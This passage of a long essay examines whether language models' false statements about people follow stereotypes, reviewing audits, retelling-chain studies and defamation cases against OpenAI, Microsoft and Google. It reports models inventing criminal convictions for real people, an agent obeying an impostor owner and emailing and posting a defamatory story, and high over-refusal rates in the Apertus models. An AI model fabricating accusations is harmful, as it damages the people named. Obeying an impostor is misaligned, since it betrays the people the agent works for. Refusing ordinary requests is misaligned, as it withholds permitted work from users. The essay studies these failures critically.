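The theorem about arbitrary facts doesn't extend to plausible content, because it assumes that every possible answer is equally likely to be correct and that one person's answer reveals nothing about another's. These assumptions are reasonable for birthdays, but not for crimes or occupations. A schema for bookkeepers, for example, is a set of beliefs about which answers are more likely, which conflicts with the assumption that all answers are equally likely.

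Even if a model has learned which answers are more likely, its errors need not fit expectations. Suppose 90 percent of convicted bookkeepers are embezzlers and 10 percent are poachers, and a model has learned these proportions but nothing about the individuals. It could choose each answer at random in the same proportions, or it could always give the likelier answer:

| | Random, in proportion | Always the likelier answer |
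|---|---|---|
| Correct | 82% | 90% |
| Calls a poacher an embezzler | 9% | 10% |
| Calls an embezzler a poacher | 9% | 0% |

A model that always gives the likelier answer makes only expected errors, while one that answers at random makes as many surprising errors as expected ones. The first model would score higher on a test that counts correct answers, so grading by accuracy might favor both guessing and falsehoods that fit expectations.

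The table covers only bookkeepers who have a conviction. Tarrowby has none, so if a user asks what he was convicted of, any crime the model names will be false. A model that picked answers at random, in proportion to the table, would call him an embezzler nine times out of ten, and one that always gave the more likely answer would do so every time.

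## Do model errors about people follow stereotypes?

Language models often produce stereotypes when they have little information about the people they describe. It is less clear whether their false statements about real, documented people also follow stereotypes, because researchers usually count such errors without sorting them by content.

### Reference letters for Kelly and Joseph

Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) studied letters of recommendation written by two models in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*. The models were ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 Turbo version) and Alpaca, an open model from Stanford University. They first had ChatGPT write 120 letters for a woman named Kelly or a man named Joseph, giving it only the person's name, gender, age and occupation. Joseph's letters contained somewhat more agentic words, which present a person as a leader or initiator, while Kelly's contained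 somewhat more communal words, which present a person as helpful and easy to get along with. This test was preliminary because it used few letters and only one name for each gender.

For the main experiment, they took biographies of actors, comedians, writers and other public figures from Wikipedia and changed the names and pronouns to make male and female versions. They then told each model to use the biography to write a letter as a prestigious member of the person's profession. ChatGPT wrote 6,028 letters, and Alpaca wrote 4,228 usable ones. Software rated each sentence as formal or informal, positive or negative, and agentic or communal.

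The men's letters scored higher on all three measures. The table shows the size of each difference relative to random variation (the *t* statistic). Values above about 1.65 are unlikely to be due to chance.

| Men's letters compared with women's | ChatGPT | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Formality | 1.48 | 3.04 |
| Positivity | 5.93 | 1.47 |
| Agency | 10.47 | 8.42 |

The difference in agency is large for both models. Because the men and women had the same careers, the difference must come from what the models added, left out or reworded depending on whether the name was a man's or a woman's.

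Wan and colleagues also tested whether the invented parts of the letters were biased. They split each letter into sentences, used another program to check whether the biography implied each one, and counted those it did not imply as hallucinations. In examples they selected, the invented sentences attributed an "easygoing nature" to a woman and "natural talent" to a man.

They then tested whether the invented sentences were more formal, positive and agentic than the whole letter for men, and less so for women. Half of the 12 tests gave significant results, and the researchers concluded that models carry over and even amplify gender bias in what they make up.

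The other half of the tests undermine this conclusion. With a one-sided test, researchers look for a difference in only one direction, and a p-value close to 1 means that the difference clearly went the other way. All six of the remaining p-values were 0.99 or 1.00. Together, the 12 results imply this pattern:

| Invented sentences compared with the whole letter | ChatGPT, men | ChatGPT, women | Alpaca, men | Alpaca, women |
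|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | higher | higher | lower | lower |
| Positivity | higher | higher | higher | higher |
| Agency | lower | lower | lower | lower |

For each model, the invented sentences differed from the rest in the same direction for men and women. ChatGPT's inventions about both men and women were less agentic than its letters as a whole. This may be because the biographies supplied the achievements and the models added the compliments. The study does not report whether the gap between men and women was wider in the invented sentences than in the whole letters, so it does not show that hallucination amplifies the bias. Its evidence of bias in the letters as a whole is much stronger.

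Many of the "hallucinations" were also not falsehoods in the ordinary sense. The claim that someone is a joy to work with can't be inferred from a biography, but it can't be proved false either. And a model that has to write as the person's colleague has to make up a working relationship. The researchers rated agency with a program they had trained on about 600 texts written by ChatGPT, and it was right about 90 percent of the time. Both models are also old. A letter that praises Edmund Tarrowby's sister for her warmth and Tarrowby for his leadership may keep her from getting a job, but that is very different from inventing a criminal conviction.

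### Made-up workers and guessed occupations

Newer audits cover more kinds of people. The largest, *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), had GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium invent more than 1.5 million people in 41 occupations, and compared them with US labor statistics. The invented workers in each occupation varied less than real ones. Nearly all the invented housekeepers were Hispanic, for example, and Black workers were almost absent from many occupations.

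This bears on whether a model names the most likely crime only as often as it occurs or nearly every time. If models treat crimes as they treat the race and gender of housekeepers, they will name the most likely crime more often than it occurs. The four models come from companies in different countries, so the pattern is probably not specific to one company's training. But these workers don't exist, so the models didn't misdescribe any real person.

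*Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports which occupations models assigned to people when the prompt only hinted at their gender, ethnicity or age. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described 95.2 percent of the men as engineers. It described 24.4 percent of the women as teachers, 22.2 percent as engineers and 21.4 percent as executives. For baby boomers, all four models chose "teacher" most often, in 30 to 70 percent of cases. These figures show which occupations a model defaults to when it has no facts about a person, but they don't measure errors, because again the prompts had no correct answer.

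*On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) found model errors that followed gender stereotypes about jobs. For each occupation, the researchers took 135 biographies of women and 135 of men, put different first names into them, and asked a model to name the person's occupation. The model was right more often when the name's gender matched the stereotype for the job. For example, it tended to misjudge a pastor with a strongly feminine name and a dietitian with a masculine one. Since the rest of the biography stayed the same, the name must have caused the extra errors.

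Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing whether errors follow expectations. It shows that a model is more likely to get a fact wrong when the fact is unexpected. It doesn't show that the wrong answer is the expected one, because accuracy is the same whether the model mistakes the female pastor for a nurse or an engineer.

Tests with ambiguous questions have a similar weakness if researchers report only accuracy. The best known is BBQ, which describes a situation involving members of two social groups and asks a question about them. In the ambiguous version, the description does not contain the answer. A question in this style might mention that a bookkeeper and a fisherman both spoke to the police about some missing money, and then ask who took it. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model is equally inaccurate whether it answers "the bookkeeper" or "the fisherman",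 so accuracy alone does not show whether its errors follow a stereotype.

### Error rates for questions about real people

OpenAI's PersonQA consists of questions about people whose answers are publicly available. OpenAI published these results in the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the two models:

| PersonQA | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47% | 59% | 36% |
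| Hallucinated | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Remainder | 37% | 8% | 16% |

If both published rates are shares of all the questions, the remainder is probably mostly questions that the model declined to answer. In that case, o1 was wrong in about 25 percent of the answers it gave (16/63), o3 in 36 percent and o4-mini in 57 percent. The newer o3 answered more questions about people correctly than o1 but also made twice as many false statements about them. OpenAI attributed this to o3's tendency to make more claims overall and said that the cause needed more research.

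Other figures from 2025 vary just as widely. *OpenAI's "Open" AI Models Drop After Six Years of Silence*, an article on the technology site Gadget Review, gave hallucination rates of 49 to 53 percent for two OpenAI models that anyone can download. The article did not name the test, but its figure of 16 percent for o1 matches o1's rate on PersonQA. OpenAI tested seven models on FActScore, which checks the individual claims in biographies that a model writes. Without web search, the share of false claims ranged from 3.7 to 37.7 percent across the models.

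The hallucination sections of OpenAI's newest system cards, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), describe tests on conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. They include no PersonQA results. OpenAI checked whether the new model made any error and whether it repeated the reported one. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5, and GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both were significantly less likely than their predecessors to repeat the reported error.

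These conversations cover all subjects, so the results don't show how often current models are wrong about people. The results may also underrepresent plausible falsehoods, because users can report only the errors they notice and are more likely to check a claim that sounds odd.

OpenAI tests whether its models treat users in stereotyped ways. In its first-person fairness test, a user gives a name such as Brian or Ashley and then asks for something, such as a fairy tale. Another model rates whether the replies to men and women differ in a harmfully stereotyped way. OpenAI found that o3 and o4-mini performed about as well as o1. A model could do well on this test and still make stereotyped errors about the people its users ask about.

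None of the PersonQA rates measure whether a model's errors follow stereotypes. Two models that are each wrong about 33 of 100 people would get the same score, even if one gave all 33 the job or crime a stranger would have guessed and the other made mistakes no stranger would have predicted.

### Asking about a lawsuit that never happened

The developers of Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing center, tested directly for false accusations against private people. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, October 2026) describes the test as part of the safety checks on two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The developers imagined a user who looks up a real person and receives damaging information that is partly wrong.

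The testers used a two-stage prompt to see whether a model would treat a made-up lawsuit as real. They also checked whether it would write a biography combining enough correct details to identify a private person with false details about their life. They tested by hand in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. They included Serbian because it has relatively little training text.

The results varied a lot by language and name. The models refused to write about the person in the vast majority of cases. When they did write, they added a disclaimer or produced text that readers could not reasonably connect to a real person. They almost always denied that there had been a lawsuit, except in Serbian. Xu and colleagues considered these results better than those of other common open models and did not delay the release.

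They give no number of names or prompts and no percentages, so nobody can compare the result with PersonQA. The refusals may also have little to do with defamation. By the end of training, the larger model refused 67.6 percent of a set of prompts designed to detect excessive refusals, and the smaller one refused 81.5 percent. Some of those prompts deserved a refusal, but a model this cautious will avoid defaming people partly because it refuses many other requests too. The Serbian result suggests that caution learned in one language may not carry over to another.

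The lawsuit test also can't show whether errors follow stereotypes, because the tester supplied the accusation. If a model answers that Tarrowby was sued, it has accepted a false premise. To find out whether the model associates bookkeepers with theft, the tester would have to let it generate the accusation.

### How to measure the direction of errors

A better experiment would compare similar people about whom a model might invent different things. Researchers could choose 1,000 bookkeepers and 1,000 fishing guides, none of whom has a criminal record, and match each bookkeeper with a guide of the same gender and country, about the same age, and with about as many mentions online. Matching online mentions matters because a model may be more likely to invent facts about a familiar name.

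Before running the model, the researchers list ten offenses and have a separate group of people rate how well each one fits each occupation. These raters find embezzlement the most expected offense for a bookkeeper and poaching the most expected for a fishing guide. The researchers then ask the model whether each person has ever had a conviction and, if so, for what. It falsely accuses 100 people in each group:

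| False accusation | Bookkeepers | Fishing guides |
|---|---|---|
| Embezzlement | 60 | 40 |
| Poaching | 10 | 30 |
| Another offense | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Of the model's 200 false accusations, 90 (45 percent) were of the expected offense, 60 against bookkeepers and 30 against guides. Choosing at random from the ten offenses would have produced about 20 such accusations, so the model seems to follow stereotypes strongly.

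But that baseline is too low, because half of this model's accusations across all occupations are of embezzlement and a fifth are of poaching. If occupation made no difference, about 50 of the 100 bookkeepers would be accused of embezzlement and about 20 of the 100 guides of poaching, for a total of 70, or 35 percent. Stereotypes therefore account for about 20 of the 200 accusations, rather than the 70 implied by the lower baseline.

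The researchers can check whether the excess of 20 is more than luck by shuffling the 200 accusations among the 200 accused people many times and counting the expected accusations each time. The count would be between 59 and 81 in about 95 percent of shuffles, so a count of 90 is good evidence that the person's occupation affects what the model makes up.

The raters have to judge which accusations fit a person before they see the model's errors, because almost any error can seem fitting afterward. If a model falsely accused a bookkeeper of poaching, for example, someone might decide that the accusation fit because he lived near a river. The researchers also have to count every false accusation, including the dull ones. Those that reach a court or a newspaper are a poor sample because people are more likely to sue or write articles over some accusations than others.

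Choosing people without convictions avoids a problem with the occupation experiment. If a person has the expected job, any wrong answer must be a less expected one, so the share of expected errors depends partly on whom the researchers picked. When nobody has a conviction, all ten accusations are false, so the model can make any of them as an error.

The same method would work for gender or nationality, for example by comparing men and women in the same job. Swapping names, as Wan and colleagues did, works only when the prompt supplies all the facts. It wouldn't work here because a model's answer about a real person depends on what it has learned about that name.

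A model's errors can lean strongly toward stereotypes and still do little harm. Another model might attribute false convictions to only 10 of the 2,000 people, 9 of them for the expected offense. Then 90 percent of its errors would match expectations instead of 45 percent, but only 9 people would have a believable false conviction attributed to them, instead of 90. A useful report would therefore give both the number of errors and how often they match stereotypes.

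### Why errors might not follow stereotypes

Developers train models to avoid stereotypes, which could push errors in the opposite direction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave more than a fifth of its women the job of engineer, far above the real share. This training might be the reason, or the model might simply default to "engineer", as its choices for men suggest. In the experiment with bookkeepers and guides, a model that had learned to avoid the expected accusation would make it clearly fewer than 70 times.

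The Apertus results suggest that training affects models differently. Late in training, developers often show a model pairs of answers and train it to favor the better one. After this stage, the larger Apertus model's accuracy on BBQ rose from 68.1 to 80.5 percent, while the smaller one's hardly changed (67.4 to 67.8 percent). Both became much more likely to refuse, so a model can become more cautious without getting much better at questions that invite stereotypes.

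Refusals could also hide a stereotype. Suppose a model associates bookkeepers with theft but usually declines to answer when asked about a bookkeeper's honesty. Few of the accusations it did make would be of embezzlement, and researchers who looked only at those might conclude that it had no such association. They would also need to report how often it refused for each group.

Many errors, such as a wrong birthday, are arbitrary, and stereotypes don't predict them. Researchers who pooled these errors with false accusations would underestimate any effect of stereotypes on the accusations.

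Models may also confuse people with similar names. If another Edmund Tarrowby had a conviction for poaching, a model might attribute it to the bookkeeper, and the error would go against the stereotype. But a model might more easily confuse two people in the same line of work, and could attribute another bookkeeper's embezzlement conviction to Tarrowby. That error would fit the stereotype even though it came from a real case. Researchers could look for such mix-ups by checking whether a false claim is true of somebody with a similar name. If it is, developers need to help the model distinguish the two people, and weakening its association between bookkeepers and theft might not help.

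## Stories passed along chains of language models

A model can also produce a falsehood about a person by retelling an accurate text. A company might use one program to summarize an article about Edmund Tarrowby, a second to put the summary into a report, and a third to answer a manager's question from the report. Each program has only the text it receives, much as each participant in Allport and Postman's experiments had only the previous person's version.

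Researchers have studied such retelling by adapting the transmission chain to language models. They give a model a text and an instruction, such as to summarize it, then give the output to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, and repeat this step. They can run hundreds of chains from one text and compare every version with the original. People retell a story from memory and may fill the gaps from a schema, but a model processes the whole previous version while it writes, so forgetting does not explain why a detail disappears.

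### Stereotypes, threats and a stolen bag

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) gave the first demonstration in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*. They gave ChatGPT material from five experiments that other researchers had run with people, and asked for a shorter version that could leave things out. They ran each chain for three steps and repeated it five times. In one story, a wife fits gender stereotypes by cooking for a dinner party where her husband hopes to win a promotion, but departs from them by going out for drinks with friends beforehand.

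ChatGPT kept more of the same kinds of content that people had kept:

| Content that survived better | Compared with | Difference in share kept (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fits gender stereotypes | Conflicts with them | 6 |
| Negative events | Positive events | 12 |
| Social information | Nonsocial information | 32 |
| Threats from a product | Other statements about it | 52 |
| Negative, social or biologically strange details in myths | Other details | 8 |

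The advantage for stereotypes was the smallest of the five. It also comes from a single story, which ChatGPT treated consistently across five repetitions, but it might treat other stories differently. Fit with expectation can't explain everything that survived, since the strange details in the myths included chin hairs that turned into spiders.

The story with positive and negative events included ambiguous details, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, either to help her or to rob her. ChatGPT mostly interpreted these details negatively, as people had. If the man were real, ChatGPT would be accusing him of a theft that the original never reported.

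ChatGPT differed from people in two ways. In the human experiment, details that conflicted with stereotypes survived better early in the chain, and stereotypical details survived better only over the chain as a whole. ChatGPT favored the stereotypical details from the first step. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that people's preferences can arise in attention, memory or the choice of what to tell, while a model's can come only from its training text. ChatGPT also kept gossip, such as a student's affair with a professor, better than other social information, possibly because the gossip was mostly negative. People had kept both equally well.

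Most of the change happened in the first step, so a single summary is enough to produce these preferences. But the experiments used only one instruction and a version of ChatGPT from January 2023, and newer models may behave differently.

### Where repeated retelling leads

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps to see how texts change by the end. They used six models, 20 starting texts and three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. They measured each version's length, reading difficulty, positivity and toxicity (rude or disrespectful language).

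They wanted to know whether texts that start out different become alike. A state toward which they move is called an attractor. To find one, the researchers fitted a straight line:

value after 50 steps = *I* + *s* × starting value

If *s* is between 0 and 1, repeating the process pulls every text toward *I*/(1 − *s*), more strongly when *s* is smaller. Suppose *I* is 0.4 and *s* is 0.2 for positivity, which runs from −1 to 1. The attractor is then 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. A gloomy text that starts at −0.5 rises to 0.3 after 50 steps and 0.46 after 100, while a cheerful one that starts at 1 falls to 0.6 and then 0.52.

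Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell almost to zero. Looser instructions produced stronger attractors, with "continue" producing the strongest and "rephrase" the weakest. The first step often predicted later ones poorly. When the instruction was to take inspiration, Mistral-7B's stories were less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step but much more toxic after nine.

None of these measures tests whether a story is true. "Edmund Tarrowby is a convicted embezzler" contains no rude words, so a chain could preserve the accusation while the story's toxicity score fell to zero.

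Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, tested whether facts survived when models translated texts from English into another language and back up to 100 times. One news article reported a fine for a lorry driver whose load of slabs had fallen off and wrecked a passing car. In the tenth version produced by translating through Thai, a bus was fined instead. By the fiftieth, the bus was receiving compensation because a rock had hit it. No stereotype about lorry drivers or buses explains why the party at fault became the injured party. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the problem. Drift was far smaller with French than with Thai, and stricter instructions and less randomness in word choice also reduced it.

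### Twenty-six details about a library

*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) is the most detailed study of what gets lost. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote a 195-word news article about a city's plan to spend $4.7 million on its libraries. It included a council vote, a survey, a quotation from the library director and objections from a councilman who expected the cost to rise. They marked 26 details in the article and passed it through 100 chains of 100 steps each, using Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. At each step, they told the model that the text came from an AI agent and gave it the instruction "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent."

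On average, 8.8 of the 26 details survived. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps, after which the chains settled at about nine details. The text shrank to about 50 words. When a final instruction asked the model to share the result with a human reader, almost none of the lost details came back.

| Detail | Share surviving 100 steps | Steps until half were gone |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the city | 100% | More than 100 |
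| City Council | 50% | More than 100 |
| Dates | 35% | 7 to 57 |
| Result of the vote | 30% | 7 to 57 |
| Quotations, percentages and durations | Under 25% | 1 to 3 |
| Claims and hedges | Under 25% | 1 |

A hedge is wording that weakens a statement, such as "likely to." The article had only two hedges, so the result for them depends heavily on those two sentences. Ghafouri and Ferrara also conclude that attributions, which tell readers who made a claim, disappear. They did not mark attributions as a separate kind of detail, but they tracked the quotations and the names of the people quoted. People's names survived more often than quotations, but in fewer than half of cases.

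A separate experiment measured certainty directly. The researchers wrote ten texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, from extremely tentative to absurdly confident, and ran 100 chains from each. On a 0-to-10 assertiveness scale, the texts started between 2.4 and 7.2 and ended close to 4.4. The tentative texts became more confident, and the overconfident ones became less confident by a larger amount. A chain could therefore make a cautious report about Tarrowby sound firmer and a furious denunciation sound more measured.

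Retelling also affected negative feelings differently than it had affected negative events with the older ChatGPT. In chains that began with a post about leaving a job, only 4 percent of the posts that expressed disgust still mainly expressed it after 100 steps, and most had become hopeful. Anger survived in 94 percent of chains, but in only 59 percent after the model rewrote the text for a human reader. Both results could hold for the same model, since emotions and events may change differently in retelling. Still, the newer result is a reason to doubt that retelling always makes a story about someone nastier.

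The researchers then recruited about 200 people for each kind of text and showed them either the original or the final version. Readers of the original library article answered 81 percent of the factual questions correctly, compared with 42 percent for readers of the final version. Only 1 percent of the second group could identify the councilman who had opposed the plan. These lower scores are little evidence of poorer memory, since readers can't recall what the text no longer contains. Readers of the final version noticed that something was missing and rated it as less informative.

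The sweetener texts, however, gained credibility after the chain. On a scale from 1 to 7, the rating rose from 3.78 to 4.42 for a tentative text and from 3.42 to 4.31 for an assertive one. But the originals were strange texts. One of the assertive ones called doubt about sweeteners "pure delusion," and almost any calmer version would sound more believable. The drop in recall and the rise in credibility also come from different texts, so the study doesn't show that people learned less from a text while trusting it more.

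All of these results come from one model and one instruction, and those for factual details come from a single invented article. Few real texts pass through 100 language models, but quotations and hedges disappeared so early that a chain of three would probably lose many of them.

### From "accused" to "did"

Suppose an article reports that a former coworker with a grudge accused Tarrowby of embezzlement. A summary might shorten this to "Tarrowby allegedly embezzled money," and a summary of that summary to "Tarrowby embezzled money." The last version is false, even though each version stays on the same subject and is only a little shorter than the one before.

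A reader needs the missing words to judge the claim. Suppose she starts from a probability of 0.2. If she knows about the grudge, she might give the coworker's word a likelihood ratio of only 2 and end at 0.33. If she sees only the last version and trusts it as much as she would a fairly reliable colleague, she gives it a ratio of 9 and ends at 0.69.

The library article accused nobody of a crime, so we can only infer that a long chain would do this to an accusation. The article's claims vanished as fast as its hedges, so a chain might instead drop the accusation along with the doubt about it, which would be harmless.

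*What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (Park, Yang and Vaniushkina, 2026) provides direct evidence about a single retelling. Small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic rewrote about 2,000 news articles, both as summaries and as short stories told by an assigned narrator. Models from the two companies that had not produced a given rewrite then checked it for several kinds of distortion. Claim laundering, the researchers' term for restating something that "police said" as plain fact, was common in both summaries and stories.

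The checkers found this kind of error more often in summaries than in stories, but the method favored that result because they could excuse a change only if it was in a story and suited the narrator. They also disagreed about these errors in more than a third of cases, and Park and colleagues claim only that such errors are common.

Other errors worked in the accused person's favor. Changes to who did what to whom were rare in summaries but up to seven times as common in stories. When the checkers could tell how such a change affected the perpetrator's responsibility, it reduced it about two thirds of the time. One article reported the arrest of a man who had allegedly raped his former partner. In the story, a conversation "escalated into an alleged sexual assault," wording that leaves out who allegedly committed it.

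Uncertainty can also be lost when an agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, stores notes for later use. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) reports that hearsay in an agent's memory turned into settled fact with all five models tested. The agent's later use of a note depended on how confident the wording was, not on where the claim came from. The paper recommends recording a claim with its original degree of certainty, since a warning label added afterward had no effect.

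Whether a hedge survives summarizing may also depend on its type. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), summaries of Japanese YouTube videos mainly removed the hesitations of ordinary speech and did not remove formal hedges in the same way. If this holds for news, "allegedly" is more likely to survive than "I think he may have."

If three programs repeat the coworker's accusation without naming him, a fourth may also count them as three independent sources. *LaunderBench* (2026), a test for research agents, treats this as a distinct error. It points out that "X told me" can introduce either a first-hand report or hearsay, so an agent has to trace where X got the information.

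### Do chatbots gossip?

In *AI Gossip* (2025), the philosophers Krueger and Osler argue that chatbots gossip about people, both to users and to one another. They define gossip as talk between a speaker and a hearer about an absent person. It goes beyond common knowledge and usually judges the absent person for breaking some norm. It also feels intimate, as if meant specifically for the hearer. They point out that companies design chatbots to feel personal and win users' trust, though they do not think chatbots are conscious or enjoy gossiping.

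Their main example is Kevin Roose, a technology reporter for the *New York Times*. In February 2023, he published an account of a two-hour conversation with the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. The chatbot called itself Sydney, told him it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. The article spread widely, and Microsoft restricted the chatbot. Friends and readers later sent Roose hostile answers about him from other chatbots. Google's Gemini wrote that his "focus on sensationalism can sometimes overshadow deeper analysis." Meta's Llama 3 produced a long complaint that ended with "I hate Kevin Roose."

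The chatbots' answers to users about Roose fit the definition of gossip fairly well, since they judge an absent person and go beyond basic facts about him. The claim that chatbots gossip to one another needs evidence that something passed between them. Krueger and Osler think the hostility spread from bot to bot because, as far as they know, no people had accused Roose of manipulating Sydney or of sensationalism. It would be hard to establish that nobody had, since so many people discussed his article. Krueger and Osler also describe how the hostility could have spread: companies collected online discussions of Sydney and used them to train other models. But people wrote those discussions, and several models could learn from them without learning from one another.

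The models may also have produced the hostility independently. When asked "How do you feel about Kevin Roose?", a model that associates him with the end of a chatbot could easily express resentment, as readers of science fiction would expect a machine to do.

Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that one got a claim from the other when the claim is expected. Suppose a model that invents a conviction for a bookkeeper chooses embezzlement 90 percent of the time and poaching 10 percent. If one model has called Tarrowby an embezzler, a second has a 90 percent chance of doing the same without contact. If contact would make the second model certain to repeat the claim, agreement is only about 1.1 times as likely with contact as without it. If both call him a poacher, agreement is 10 times as likely with contact. Even then, both might have copied the same web page. A better test would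 be to publish one model's odd, invented claim about a fictional person and check whether models later trained with that page repeat it and models trained without it do not.

Someone can arrange for a false claim to pass in text from one program to another. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a researcher posing as an agent's owner told it a defamatory story and asked it to spread the story. The agent emailed its contacts and tried to post the story on a site for other agents. Because it was obeying an impostor rather than gossiping spontaneously, this case is closer to another possibility that Krueger and Osler raise, that people might feed gossip to bots in order to spread it.

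They also call gossip between bots "feral." People have to keep gossip believable, because a wildly implausible story makes the hearer doubt the teller. They argue that no such norm restrains bots, which can keep embellishing and exaggerating. The chain experiments give this little support. Gemini's versions got shorter and calmer, and ChatGPT favored details that fit stereotypes. Most of the instructions given to the models asked for summaries or important points, which discourages embellishment, and looser instructions might allow more of it. But if a model's training already favors what people usually write, its stories can stay believable without a social norm, which could make its falsehoods harder to catch than feral ones.

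Krueger and Osler defend the word "gossip" against the possible objection that it is just another name for slander. They argue that the boundaries are fuzzy for people too, and that the word draws attention to harms other than a user's false belief. The person discussed may lose work or friends and never learn why. A chatbot that tells someone to eat rocks doesn't harm a third party in this way, but defamation law has long dealt with such harm. The word "gossip" also suggests motives and private conversations between machines, and the Roose case offers no good evidence of either.

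The term "gossip" is more useful for remarks that nobody can prove false. If a chatbot tells an employer that Tarrowby is "not someone people trust with money," he can't refute it with a court record, and he may never find out about it. If the chatbot says he has a conviction for embezzlement, "false statement" is the better description, because the employer then knows what to check.

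## Reporters, whistleblowers and informants described as criminals

Some false accusations by language models reverse a person's role in a real crime. ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's search summaries have each described a man as the offender in events he had exposed, covered as a journalist or helped investigate.

### Brian Hood and the banknote bribes

Brian Hood was chief financial officer of Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank. In 2005, he discovered that the company was bribing foreign officials to win contracts for printing banknotes, and he alerted the authorities, according to iTnews' *Reserve Bank whistleblower alleges ChatGPT defamation*. Nearly ten years of court proceedings followed. Prosecutors never charged Hood, and the Supreme Court of Victoria commended his courage.

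By early 2023, Hood was mayor of a shire northwest of Melbourne. Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023) reports that members of the public told him ChatGPT was naming him as one of the guilty parties. Hood later told The Courier, a regional newspaper, that the answers ran to five or six paragraphs. He said some of the paragraphs had entirely correct names, dates and places, but the answers then stated that he had been found guilty and had spent 30 months in jail. A reader who checked a few of the dates would have found them right and had more reason to trust the rest.

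Hood's lawyers sent OpenAI a concerns notice, the first formal step in an Australian defamation case, on March 21, 2023. He says the company ignored it at first, then replied aggressively and relied on a small disclaimer on its website. OpenAI later corrected the newer version of ChatGPT and made the older one return an error message when users asked about Hood's past. Hood dropped the case, mainly because of the cost. Derek Wilding writes in *Test case tanks* that it would also have been difficult to prove that anyone beyond the first user had seen the claim.

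The error message came from a filter on names. An Ars Technica article in the AI Incident Database reports that ChatGPT broke off the conversation whenever a user mentioned one of several people, and that Hood was probably the first. The filter did not apply to other companies' programs that used OpenAI's models. It stopped ChatGPT from accusing Hood, but also from telling anyone that he was the whistleblower, and it presumably blocked answers about every other Brian Hood.

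### Martin Bernklau's court reports

Martin Bernklau covered trials in the German city of Tübingen for many years. In 2024, he typed his name into Microsoft's Copilot, a chatbot that searches the web before it answers. He wanted to see how it would describe his articles. Copilot described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a con man who preyed on widowed people. He had reported on cases like these. Copilot also gave out his address and telephone number.

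Bernklau filed a criminal complaint, but local prosecutors declined to pursue it because no human had made the statements. After a data protection authority contacted Microsoft, the answers disappeared for a few days, then came back.

### James Keene and the serial killer

James Keene did commit a crime, pleading guilty in 1997 to conspiracy to distribute drugs and receiving a ten-year sentence. The FBI then recruited him to gather evidence in prison against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, in exchange for a pardon. Keene's conviction was later expunged. His memoir about this became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*.

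Keene sued Google over four AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's search engine writes above its list of results. They appeared in May and June 2025, three of them in response to a search for his net worth and one to a search asking whether he was still alive. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes the ruling of September 14, 2026, in which Judge Thomas Durkin decided which of the four could go forward:

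| What the AI Overview stated about Keene | May the claim proceed? |
|---|---|
| He is serving life without parole for multiple convictions | Yes |
| He is serving life without parole for murdering three women | Yes |
| He had a conviction for drug trafficking | No |
| He is serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina | Yes |

The claim that was dropped was close to what Keene had pleaded guilty to. Each Overview cited and linked to a Wikipedia page that did not contain the false statements.

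Google argued that its Overviews carry a warning that they may include mistakes, and that users could have checked the linked page. Durkin answered that the parties disagreed about whether the warning had appeared, since Keene's lawyers had run test searches and found none. At this stage he had to accept Keene's account. He also thought that an ordinary person who searches for someone's net worth wants facts, and that a citation makes further research seem unnecessary. Google also relied on *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia case that OpenAI won, but Durkin found that a journalist who knowingly asks a chatbot to summarize a document is in a very different position from someone doing a basic Google search. The ruling does not decide whether Google defamed Keene.

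Keene says that he complained three times in 2025 and that Google apologized and blamed its AI. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes the amended complaint he filed on October 14, 2026. He alleges that the claim about Butner reappeared in June 2026, a year after his complaints, and that later Overviews called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a former drug "kingpin." He also alleges that another Overview attributed to him a ten-year sentence for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy. Keene says he never sold guns or faced a weapons charge. The court treats him as a limited public figure, so he must prove actual malice, meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. He argues that Google's seventeen months of inaction after his complaints show actual malice. The complaint asks for at least $2.5 million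 on its first page and, apparently, at least $250 million further on.

Many people would expect a drug dealer to have guns, so a program that adds guns to a real drug conviction has produced a schema-consistent falsehood. Participants who retold Allport and Postman's battle scene added a chaplain in much the same way. The life sentence can't have come about like this, because a drug conviction does not lead anyone to expect three murders. The sentence fits Hall much better, as he is the man serving life without parole in Butner.

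### How an informant could become the killer

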